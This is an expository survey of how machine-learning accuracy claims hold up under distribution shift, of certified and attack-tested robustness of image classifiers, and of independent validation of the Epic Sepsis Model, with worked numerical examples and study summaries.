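Suppose the slope is 0.8, the intercept is -0.5 and a model has a source accuracy of 95%. The probit of 95% is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.816, and 79% of the area under the bell curve lies to the left of that point, so the forecast target accuracy is 79%. A model with 97% source accuracy has a forecast of 84%, so two more points of source accuracy raise the forecast by five points.

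Lines fitted to real results can be very accurate. For the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, a later study of 50 ImageNet models found a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of -0.309. From the original scores, that line forecasts 66.7% for ResNet-152 and 43.9% for AlexNet, close to the measured 67.0% and 44.0%. But finding the slope and intercept requires labeling target images, as Recht and colleagues did.

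Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified account of how a line could arise, in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The shift shrinks the distance between the two centres to a fraction α of the original, spreads the points out by a factor γ, and pushes the clouds in a random direction. The probit accuracy of a linear classifier is then multiplied by about α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the models, so the relationship can fail when a shift acts on the features that the models have learned to use.

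### From a finding to a rule

Miller and colleagues wrote in their introduction that "improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well", where in-distribution means source and out-of-distribution means target. Elsewhere they are more careful, saying that not all shifts show the line and that its uses are conditional. They formally conjecture that target accuracy stays within one percentage point of the line, but only for named pairs of datasets and models trained in the standard way on source data. They say their experiments support the conjecture but do not prove it.

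Many readers took away the broader version. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the machine-learning researcher Olawale Salaudeen describes a trend in his field of assuming that standard training on very large datasets "guarantees accurate performance in deployment". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that researchers commonly interpret the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that goes with the right answer in the source data but not elsewhere, such as the grass behind the cows in most photographs of them.

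### Where the line breaks

The best-known exception in the original paper is Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. A model has to judge whether each image contains tumour. The target images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread stayed wide when each model's accuracy was averaged over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, narrowed the spread but did not remove it.

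Miller and colleagues also found a weaker linear fit when they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. In a test on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that were not, so a developer there would also need to know which line applies.

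On Camelyon17, source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy, and the two can even be inversely correlated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten epochs and with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, the retrained versions with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy.

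These models differed little in source accuracy, and the pattern was sometimes visible only on enlarged plots. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 models with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features from one another. Across this wider range, target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

They also showed how an earlier study could have missed this. When they kept only the standard models with ten epochs of retraining and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared. The plot showed only a vertical streak of models with the same source accuracy and very different target accuracies.

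The clearest evidence from Camelyon17 comes from thousands of deliberately varied models, which a developer would seldom train. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, of varying strength, in four of the five other datasets they tested with ordinary training methods. In one of these four, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading cue, the epoch with the best source accuracy was often a poor choice for the target.

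Wrong labels in the training data can also make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the label. In one version of the data, they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every corrupted label, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weakly positive among networks that were trained on the corrupted labels but had not memorised them.

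This happens because the useful features cannot account for a wrong label. To memorise it, a network has to use irrelevant features, and those may change at the target. More data doesn't necessarily help. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger noisy datasets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the reversal on real images also needed the shortcut. The satellite experiment therefore shows that the line can reverse but gives little evidence of how often it does.

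### Tests that cannot reveal a shortcut

Most public tests show the line, but *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and two colleagues, argues that this is poor evidence that such exceptions are rare. A test can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the target data. If it keeps working, models that use it do well on both the familiar and the target data, and the line appears. The line may therefore be common because of which test sets researchers have chosen.

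Stanford HAI uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Suppose that 80% of the source X-rays with a collapsed lung show a tube. A model that looks only for the tube finds 80% of cases, and a model that looks at the lung itself finds 70%. At a second hospital that takes its X-rays at the same stage of treatment, the results are again 80% and 70%, so accuracy on the source data correctly predicts which model does better. Patients who have not been diagnosed yet have no tube, so the first model finds none of their collapsed lungs, while the second still finds 70%.

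Salaudeen, Koyejo and their colleagues applied their criteria to image datasets from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS. They concluded that many of these datasets show the line and are therefore misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts. For such tests, they advise researchers to prefer datasets without the line and not to average results over both kinds.

Even if this argument is right, the line still describes the datasets that show it. A developer whose target data differ from the source data in a similar way can still use it, and Miller and colleagues say it is reasonable to expect a line under similar shifts. A dataset without a line is not necessarily a good test of shortcuts, since random noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10 with no shortcut involved.

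Models' accuracy on familiar data can correlate linearly with their accuracy on a whole target dataset, but not with their accuracy on some subsets of its images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches target data for such subsets, and it found coherent ones in widely used benchmarks. A high R² for the whole target set is therefore weak evidence about any particular group within it. Because the algorithm looks for failures, though, its success doesn't show how likely a clinic's patients are to resemble one of those subsets.

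### Fifteen blood-cell encoders

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, August 2026) tested source performance as a guide to choosing among finished medical models. The study compared 15 encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into an embedding. Some had trained on images of blood cells, some on images of tissue and some on general photographs. Sharma and Tapadiva left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each to recognise five types of white blood cell.

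They used four public collections that differ in scanner, laboratory and preparation. They scored the encoders by macro-F1, which is high when a model finds most cells of each type with few false positives, and which counts rare and common types equally. A perfect score is 1. With the Acevedo collection as the source, the encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on its images. The best score any encoder reached on each of the other three collections was 0.648, 0.704 and 0.450.

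The ranking of the encoders changed too. DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell specialist, was first on the source images but tenth on the MLL23 collection, even though its original training had included images from MLL23. It scored 0.552 there, against 0.704 for the best encoder. Part of the gap came from image size. At the resolution best suited to it, DinoBloom-L rose to a middle rank, still behind its own smaller version.

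Sharma and Tapadiva then used each collection in turn as the source, which gave 12 pairs of source and target. The rank correlation between source and target scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.68, with a median of 0.45. In 8 of the 12 transfers, the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target. When they replaced the linear classifier with one that copies the label of the most similar training image, the correlations were higher, from 0.34 to 0.88, so the correlation depends partly on the classifier used with the encoder.

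These numbers do not refute the linear trend. Sharma and Tapadiva point out that source scores this close together provide almost no variation for fitting a line, and correlations over 15 encoders are imprecise. But developers often choose among models that all do very well on source data. With Acevedo as the source, the encoder with the highest source score matched the best encoder on one target, but scored 0.064 below the best on another and 0.151 below on MLL23.

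### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data

Suppose the rural clinic has thousands of X-rays and no labels for them. Several methods use such images to estimate accuracy directly.

Average thresholded confidence, a method proposed by Garg and colleagues, starts with source images that the model did not train on. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 such images, the developer sorts them by the model's confidence and sets a threshold, perhaps 0.70, so that 100 images fall below it, matching the number of errors. The developer then counts how many of the clinic's unlabelled images fall below the same threshold. If 180 out of 1,000 do, the estimated error is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%. A variant replaces confidence with entropy, which reflects how the model spreads its probability over all the possible answers.

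The method can misjudge individual images and still estimate the model's overall accuracy correctly. It assumes that the share of images above the threshold equals the share the model gets right, at the clinic as well as on the source data. The two shares were nearly equal in many of Garg and colleagues' tests. The entropy variant's estimates had an average error of 0.8 percentage points on one group of natural ImageNet shifts and about 4 points on damaged CIFAR-10 images.

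The method did worse when familiar classes had unfamiliar members, as when a model learns the class "dog" from terriers and is then tested on spaniels. Its average errors on four datasets of this kind were between 6.6 and 18.3 points. Garg and colleagues also constructed a case in which the method overestimates accuracy, where the target examples lie closer to the boundary between the classes than the source examples.

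Confident mistakes are the obvious danger. In the blood-cell study, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.4 points on source images to 35 points on the other collections. On MLL23, the encoders' ranking by average confidence was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with their true ranking. Sharma and Tapadiva did not report testing a confidence threshold, but a threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones if a new scanner makes the model equally confident in both.

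Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several models in place of one model's confidence. Their simpler algorithm has three steps:

1. For every pair of networks, measure how often the two give the same answer, first on source images and then on unlabelled target images.
2. Put these agreement rates on the probit scale and fit a straight line, with source agreement on one axis and target agreement on the other.
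3. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source images, and use the slope and intercept from step 2 to forecast its accuracy on the target.

A second version also uses the agreement rates of the network in question, and solves for the accuracies of all the networks together. It needs at least three networks, which can be checkpoints from a single training run.

Step 3 works only if the line for agreement has the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines usually matched closely for neural networks, and they say there was no reason to expect this. The lines did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests, even when those models' accuracies lay on the same line as the networks' accuracies.

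Baek and colleagues compared the second version of their method with thresholded confidence. The table gives the average error of each, in percentage points, and the R² of the agreement line.

| Target data | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
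| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The slopes differed on CIFAR-10.2. The agreement line was almost perfectly straight, but its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracy line. As a result, for a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

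The method can fail more badly when the networks share an error. Suppose the clinic's scanner prints a mark in the corner of each film, and every candidate network has learned from the source data to treat that mark as a sign of pneumonia. The networks then give the same wrong answers. If each pair agrees as often at the clinic as on source data, the fitted slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so the method forecasts no loss of accuracy. Networks that learned from the same data are likely to share such a shortcut.

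### Checking and strengthening the line

Baek and colleagues' main reply to such worries is that a user can check whether agreement falls on a line before relying on it. In their tests, agreement fell on a line in the same cases where accuracy did. On Camelyon17, for example, the R² for agreement was only 0.226, so a developer would have known, without any labels from the new hospital, that source accuracy was a poor guide there. Thresholded confidence has no such check. However, checking the agreement line can't catch shared errors, because networks that are wrong together can produce a perfectly straight line.

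The mix of cases can also affect how well a selection rule works. In the blood-cell study, a rule based on agreement had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true scores on MLL23, but Sharma and Tapadiva tested it only on samples with equal numbers of each cell type. Another rule that needs no labels ranks encoders higher when their answers are spread evenly over the cell types. It picked out the best encoder on the balanced samples, but most white cells in normal blood are neutrophils, so a good encoder's answers should be uneven. With realistic or skewed mixes, the encoder chosen by this rule scored between 0.25 and 0.37 below the best one, and choosing by source accuracy alone worked better.

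Another approach is to change the models so that the line fits them. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using unlabelled target data, for example by rescaling its embeddings to the average and spread of the new images. Kim and colleagues found that adapted models followed the lines for both accuracy and agreement more closely, even under shifts such as random noise, where the fit had been weak.

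Adaptation that tightens the line makes forecasts more dependable, but it can also make the model less accurate. When Sharma and Tapadiva rescaled embeddings in this way, scores improved on balanced samples but fell by 0.07 to 0.08 on samples that were mostly neutrophils, because the most common cell type dominated the average. A version that gave each predicted type equal weight raised the average score in all 18 of their scenarios, by 0.059 overall, though some encoders still got worse in some scenarios.

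### A test with a stated margin

All of these methods produce an estimate, and a buyer may easily read "82%" as a promise. The *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a decision, either "suitable" or "inconclusive". It tests whether accuracy on a user's data is lower than on the provider's test data by more than a margin chosen in advance. Pouget and colleagues suggest that such a filter could support service agreements that an outsider can audit.

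The provider first uses labelled source images to train a small model that predicts, from signals such as confidence and entropy, how likely each of the main model's answers is to be right. The filter averages these probabilities over the provider's test set and over the user's unlabelled images. It then compares the two averages with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test assumes that the main model is less accurate on the user's images than on the test set by more than a set margin, unless the user's data provide enough evidence against this.

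Suppose the average probability is 90% for 3,000 test images and 88% for 300 X-rays from the clinic, and individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points. With a margin of 5 points, the lowest acceptable average for the clinic is 85%, so its 88% is 3 points above the limit. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, which makes 3 points about 2.5 standard errors. The usual 5% test requires about 1.65, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 30 X-rays, the standard error would be 3.7 points and the filter would return "inconclusive".

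The 5% is a limit on how often the filter outputs "suitable" when accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. It holds only if the user's images are a representative sample and the data meet the statistical test's assumptions of independence and normality. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift, where the relation between images and labels stays the same, and it does not handle label shift. Like the clinic's floor, the filter's result applies only to average accuracy.

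The most demanding condition concerns the predicted probabilities. They must be right on average in both places, or the provider must know how far off they are and correct the margin:

corrected margin = margin + overestimate on source − overestimate on target

Say the true accuracy at the clinic is 84%, so the 88% is 4 points too high, while the 90% for the test set is correct. The real drop is then 6 points, and the filter should not have passed the model. The corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 4, or 1 point, so the lowest acceptable value is 89%. The clinic's 88% is below that, so the answer is "inconclusive". Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible without knowing these errors.

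In their experiments, they set the margin to zero instead of correcting it. Even so, in nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's data, though it made occasional mistakes when the drop was smaller. Those tests reuse 46 sets of user images and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent tests would. Source accuracy also already forecasts target accuracy well on satellite images. It does not on Camelyon17, which was not among the three datasets they used.

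To correct the margin, Pouget and colleagues recommend that the provider periodically collect a small labelled sample from a user. If the clinic labels 300 X-rays for this, it can also calculate the 82.9% floor directly, without any model of which answers are likely to be right. The filter is more useful between audits, when unlabelled X-rays arrive every day. Its results then depend on the predicted probabilities being no further off than at the last audit.

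## Certified radii and attack tests for image classifiers

New scanners and new patients change a model's inputs by accident, but people sometimes change them on purpose. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a human to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers report resistance to such changes with two numbers that are easy to confuse.

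*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still gets right after a chosen attack program has searched for a damaging change of limited size. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the model gets right and for which a proof shows that no change of that size can alter the answer. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 images right. Of those 800, an attack program finds damaging changes for 100, and a proof covers 500. Robust accuracy is then 70% and certified accuracy is 50%. Accuracy against the best possible attack is somewhere between the two, because a better program might find damaging changes for more images and a better proof might cover more.

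### Randomized smoothing

Proofs about large neural networks are hard to obtain. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the difficulty by proving something about a vote instead. Their method works with any classifier, including the network that looks for pneumonia in the clinic's X-rays:

1. Make 100 copies of the X-ray and add random noise to every pixel of each. Run the network on the copies and note the most common answer.
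2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the network gives that answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the answer's true share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the answer together with a radius. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The second step needs new copies for the same reason that the clinic has to settle on a model before it looks at its 300 test cases. The radius comes from the probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used for their lines:

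radius = noise × probit(lower bound on the vote share)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies of the X-ray "pneumonia". The lower bound on the vote share is about 0.99. The probit of 0.99 is 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. No change to the X-ray smaller than 1.16 can alter the outcome of the vote.

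A change to the X-ray moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can shift only gradually. Cohen and colleagues calculated how fast it could shift for the worst possible network. A 99% share could drop to 91% after a change of 0.5, to 63% after a change of 1.0 and to 50% at 1.16. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone.

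The noise that makes the proof possible also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet and found a steep trade-off:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same smoothed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later models do better. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a larger network that first removes some of the noise reaches a certified accuracy of 51.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.2% at 0.75.

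### What the radius covers

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A model that answers "no pneumonia" to everything wins all 100,000 votes on every X-ray, so at a noise level of 0.5 it gets the largest radius the procedure can give, about 1.9, for sick and healthy patients alike. Real models give certified wrong answers too. The larger network that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested was certified at radius 0.5 on 68.4% of the ImageNet images but was both certified and right on only 51.6%, so about a quarter of its certified answers were wrong.

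The radius also refers to one particular measure of change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Cohen and colleagues point out that a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels out of 255. If the clinic's scanner made every pixel two levels brighter, a greyscale X-ray 224 pixels square would change by 1.76. A person would hardly notice this change, but it is well outside the radius of 1.16. The network may handle it well, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

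Cohen and colleagues certify the vote over noisy copies of an image, which differs from the network's answer to the original image. Certifying one ImageNet image took them 110 seconds. They also describe a faster procedure that uses 100 noisy copies and takes 0.15 seconds, though in one test it returned no answer for 12% of images. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make this happen far more often. If a vendor certifies the vote but ships the plain network because it is faster, the certificate does not cover the product.

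Certificates remain valid under distribution shift because the proof doesn't depend on where an image came from. The clinic can run the procedure on its own X-rays, without labels, and each certificate will be as valid as one issued at the university hospital. But the 49% in the table, like any other accuracy figure, applies only to images like those it was measured on, in this case 500 ImageNet photographs.

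### Certified robustness and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, that certified robustness does not yet mean that a model is secure. They write for other certification researchers and propose ways to close the gaps they identify.

They warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness may create security risks. A hospital that takes "certified" to mean "secure" might, for example, stop checking where its images come from. The field's own wording makes certificates easy to misread. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that when a certificate accepts an input, "we can safely use the prediction". A specialist would understand that no small change has altered the answer, but a hospital manager would probably think the answer is right. The abstract by Cohen and colleagues is harder to misread because it gives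 the certified accuracy, the type of change and its maximum size in a single phrase, though a manager would still need someone to explain the distance measure.

Cullen and colleagues also describe a paradox they call "detection without distinction". A small radius shows that a slight change could alter the answer, but not whether anyone has made such a change. The procedure uses only the image it receives, so a borderline X-ray that nobody has touched can have the same small radius as one that an attacker has altered.

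Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that a large enough certified radius makes the distinction unnecessary. If the received X-ray has a radius of 1.16 and any tampering moved it by less than that, the model gives the same answer it would have given for the original, so the hospital can use the answer without knowing whether anyone tampered with the image.

This works as long as attackers stay within the limit, and nothing forces them to. If someone moves the X-ray by 5, the classifier can get the altered image wrong and still have a large certified radius around it. The brightness example shows that a change can exceed the radius and still be very hard to see, although the limit is usually justified on the grounds that larger changes would be visible. Whether a certificate provides security therefore depends mostly on what attackers can do in practice, and the proof rests on an assumption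 about that.

A second argument for certificates is that they are cautious. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) notes that the true robustness of classifiers is often at least twice the certified bound. In its own test, on images of rotated digits, the smallest damaging change that a search found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. Some of that gap may be due to the search, since a better one might have found smaller changes.

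Certificates are also easier to refute than attack results. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that a single damaging change inside the radius disproves a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 70% already allows for failures on 30% of images, so no single failure can disprove it. With smoothing, one certificate in a thousand may be false by chance, so a critic would need more than one counterexample. The objections in *Position* concern what a certificate leaves out and don't suggest the proofs are wrong.

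### Comparing certified models

Cullen and colleagues also complain that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification methods. Research on smoothing supports this complaint. Many papers rank models by average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, with wrong answers counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that a model that always gives the same answer can achieve an arbitrarily high average if the procedure uses enough noisy copies.

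In one example with two equally common classes, one model always names the first class, so it is wrong half the time. The other classifies every image correctly, with 90% of the noisy copies of each image voting for the right class. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant model has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies the accurate model leads, 0.756 to 0.750, and with 200 the constant model leads again, 0.913 to 0.909.

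Developers can also raise the average radius by improving results that are already good. With a noise level of 1, raising the vote share on an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising it on a hard image from 0 to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that every specialised training method they examined gave a lower vote share on hard images than simply training on noisy images did. They then set a new record for average radius on CIFAR-10 by deliberately dropping hard images from training and giving extra weight to easy ones. They also found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that used customised models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

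Comparisons are better organised for software that proves properties of a network by analysing its internal structure. Its developers hold a yearly contest, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports the latest results.

Researchers have begun to use the word "certificate" for weaker guarantees. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a "proxy certificate" that needs 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. The proxy approves or rejects each image, and an approval is wrong if tampering has changed the model's answer. The method guarantees that, on average, wrong approvals make up no more than 5% of all future images, including those the proxy rejects. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of ImageNet images, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be wrong. The measured rate of wrong approvals was much lower,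 at 0.26% of all images.

Unlike the original certificate, the proxy needs unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used, and its guarantee can fail if the images there change. It can also exceed the 5% limit for particular classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets. But a buyer who has learned that a certificate is a proof about an individual image will misunderstand this one unless somebody explains the difference.

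### Defences that passed weak tests

Most defences have no certificate, and their developers rely on robust accuracy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most defences proposed without proofs had later failed against stronger attacks. The developers had often reported high scores, but those scores showed only that one particular attack program had failed to find a damaging change. Some defences interfered with the program's search without making the model more stable.

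Researchers responded by standardising the tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack programs that users don't need to tune. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses it. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under the stricter testing. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack has since become the standard tool and has been used to test more than 50 models.

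A shared test makes it harder for developers to pick a weak attack that their model can withstand, but it can't rule out a stronger attack later. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, lists "a fixed attack suite represents safety" among the assumptions that researchers rely on without checking. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists only defended models, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how they compare with undefended ones. *VanillaBench* finds that defended models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images, especially on harder datasets. A clinic that faces few attackers could choose the top model on the leaderboard and get more wrong diagnoses than with an undefended model.

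### The reliability of the tests

A weak attack program can produce a high robust accuracy, so the programs also need testing. For *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from public software libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran all of them against five CIFAR-10 models and a selection against four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest change found by any program that made the model misclassify it. They then scored each program from 0 to 100% by how closely it matched these best results.

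Implementations of the same attack can score very differently. In one CIFAR-10 test, an attack's original code scored 90.9%, while the version in a popular library scored about 26%. The library version restarted its search five times where the original ran it once, so it used up its passes before searching for smaller changes. The gap might have been smaller with more passes. Someone who tested a model with the weaker version would probably report a higher robust accuracy and have no reason to suspect a problem.

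Using the original code doesn't reliably fix this. On ImageNet, with two other distance measures, the original version of the same attack scored 36% and 39%, while a version from a different library scored 96% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some programs crash, which at least alerts the user. No single program matched the best known result on every image, so the researchers suggest combining several.

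Researchers sometimes use "certify" for tests as well as proofs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the AttackBench work, refer to "the evaluation tests used to certify adversarial robustness". An attack test can't certify anything in Cohen and colleagues' sense of the word. The summary connects such testing to the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, so regulators may have to interpret attack-test results too.

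Even with good attack programs, the ranking of defences depends on how large a change to an image the tester allows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every defence changed position when the size limit differed from the one RobustBench uses. With one distance measure, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and with another, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Even a developer who only wants to know which defence is better therefore has to decide how large an attack to expect.

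Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy over the whole range of sizes. The combinations of attacks they selected did at least as well as AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences held back for testing. For one distance measure, they did so on 12 of the 13, with about half of AutoAttack's maximum number of passes. Their method measures how close a combination comes to the strongest result from a large pool of known attacks, but an attack outside the pool could still do better.

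Robust accuracy is also an average, and Jung and Szyller looked for differences between images that it can obscure. They mislabeled 1% of a training set, choosing images that small changes were likely to push from one class to another, and trained a defended network on the altered set. When the network had learned a false label, a small change to the image made it predict the original label 91.1% of the time. On ordinary images, changes within the same size limit turned a right answer into a wrong one 36.8% of the time.

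Comparing these two figures is unfair because the researchers picked images that were easy to push across the boundary, and each false label conflicted with what the network had learned from similar images. The 91.1% is therefore weak evidence of how often real inputs are this fragile. But adding the planted images hardly changed standard robust accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that number would not have noticed them.

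## The Epic sepsis alarm in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model produced alerts about real patients, whereas the models discussed so far mostly classified images in research tests, where errors harmed nobody. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the sepsis model while its accuracy figures still came from the company that made it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't tell which infected patients are about to get much worse.

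Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. It built the sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, penalised during training to keep its weights small. It multiplies items in a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a risk score. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

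By 2021, 170 Epic customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, used the model. Fierce Healthcare reports that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Epic's internal documents and data it had released jointly with some health systems. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation.

### The Michigan test

The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's own academic hospital system in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, so a random patient with sepsis had a higher score than a random patient without it only 63% of the time. The hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic suggested. The results were:

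| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

About one alert in eight was right, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. It did better than chance, since the same number of random alerts would have caught about 460 cases instead of 843. But many of the 843 patients were already receiving treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

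The table shows that when the model gave no alert, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time. This is only slightly better than assuming that no patient had sepsis, which would have been right for 93% of all the hospitalizations.

An AUROC is easy to misread as the share of cases a model identifies. The Epic model identified 33% of sepsis cases, but Hospital Pharmacy Europe put the figure at 63% and said the manufacturer had reported 76 to 83%. Those numbers were AUROCs. The share of cases identified can't be worked out from an AUROC alone, because it depends on where the hospital sets the threshold.

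### Two definitions of sepsis

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill for it. It also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians miss some cases and notice others late, so a model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis.

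The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh says that Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, but that its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic's definition used treatment and billing as a proxy for the disease.

A later test of Epic's redesigned model shows that its measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared one set of scores, for 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure (2,366 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's (3,881 cases) and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which most researchers use (5,832 cases). The model and patients were the same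 each time, so the 0.09 range comes entirely from differences in what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

### Scores from after the doctor has acted

The software updates its score throughout a patient's stay, so an evaluator has to decide which scores to count. Suppose a patient's score is 4 at ten in the morning. At eleven a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. These orders appear in the record, and the score rises to 9. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon, and by two o'clock the score is 12. An evaluator who takes the highest score of the whole stay uses the 12. One who stops at noon uses the 9, and one who stops when the doctor ordered the culture uses the 4, which is below the alert threshold. The doctor could have learned something new only from the 4, because the other two scores came after the doctor already suspected sepsis.

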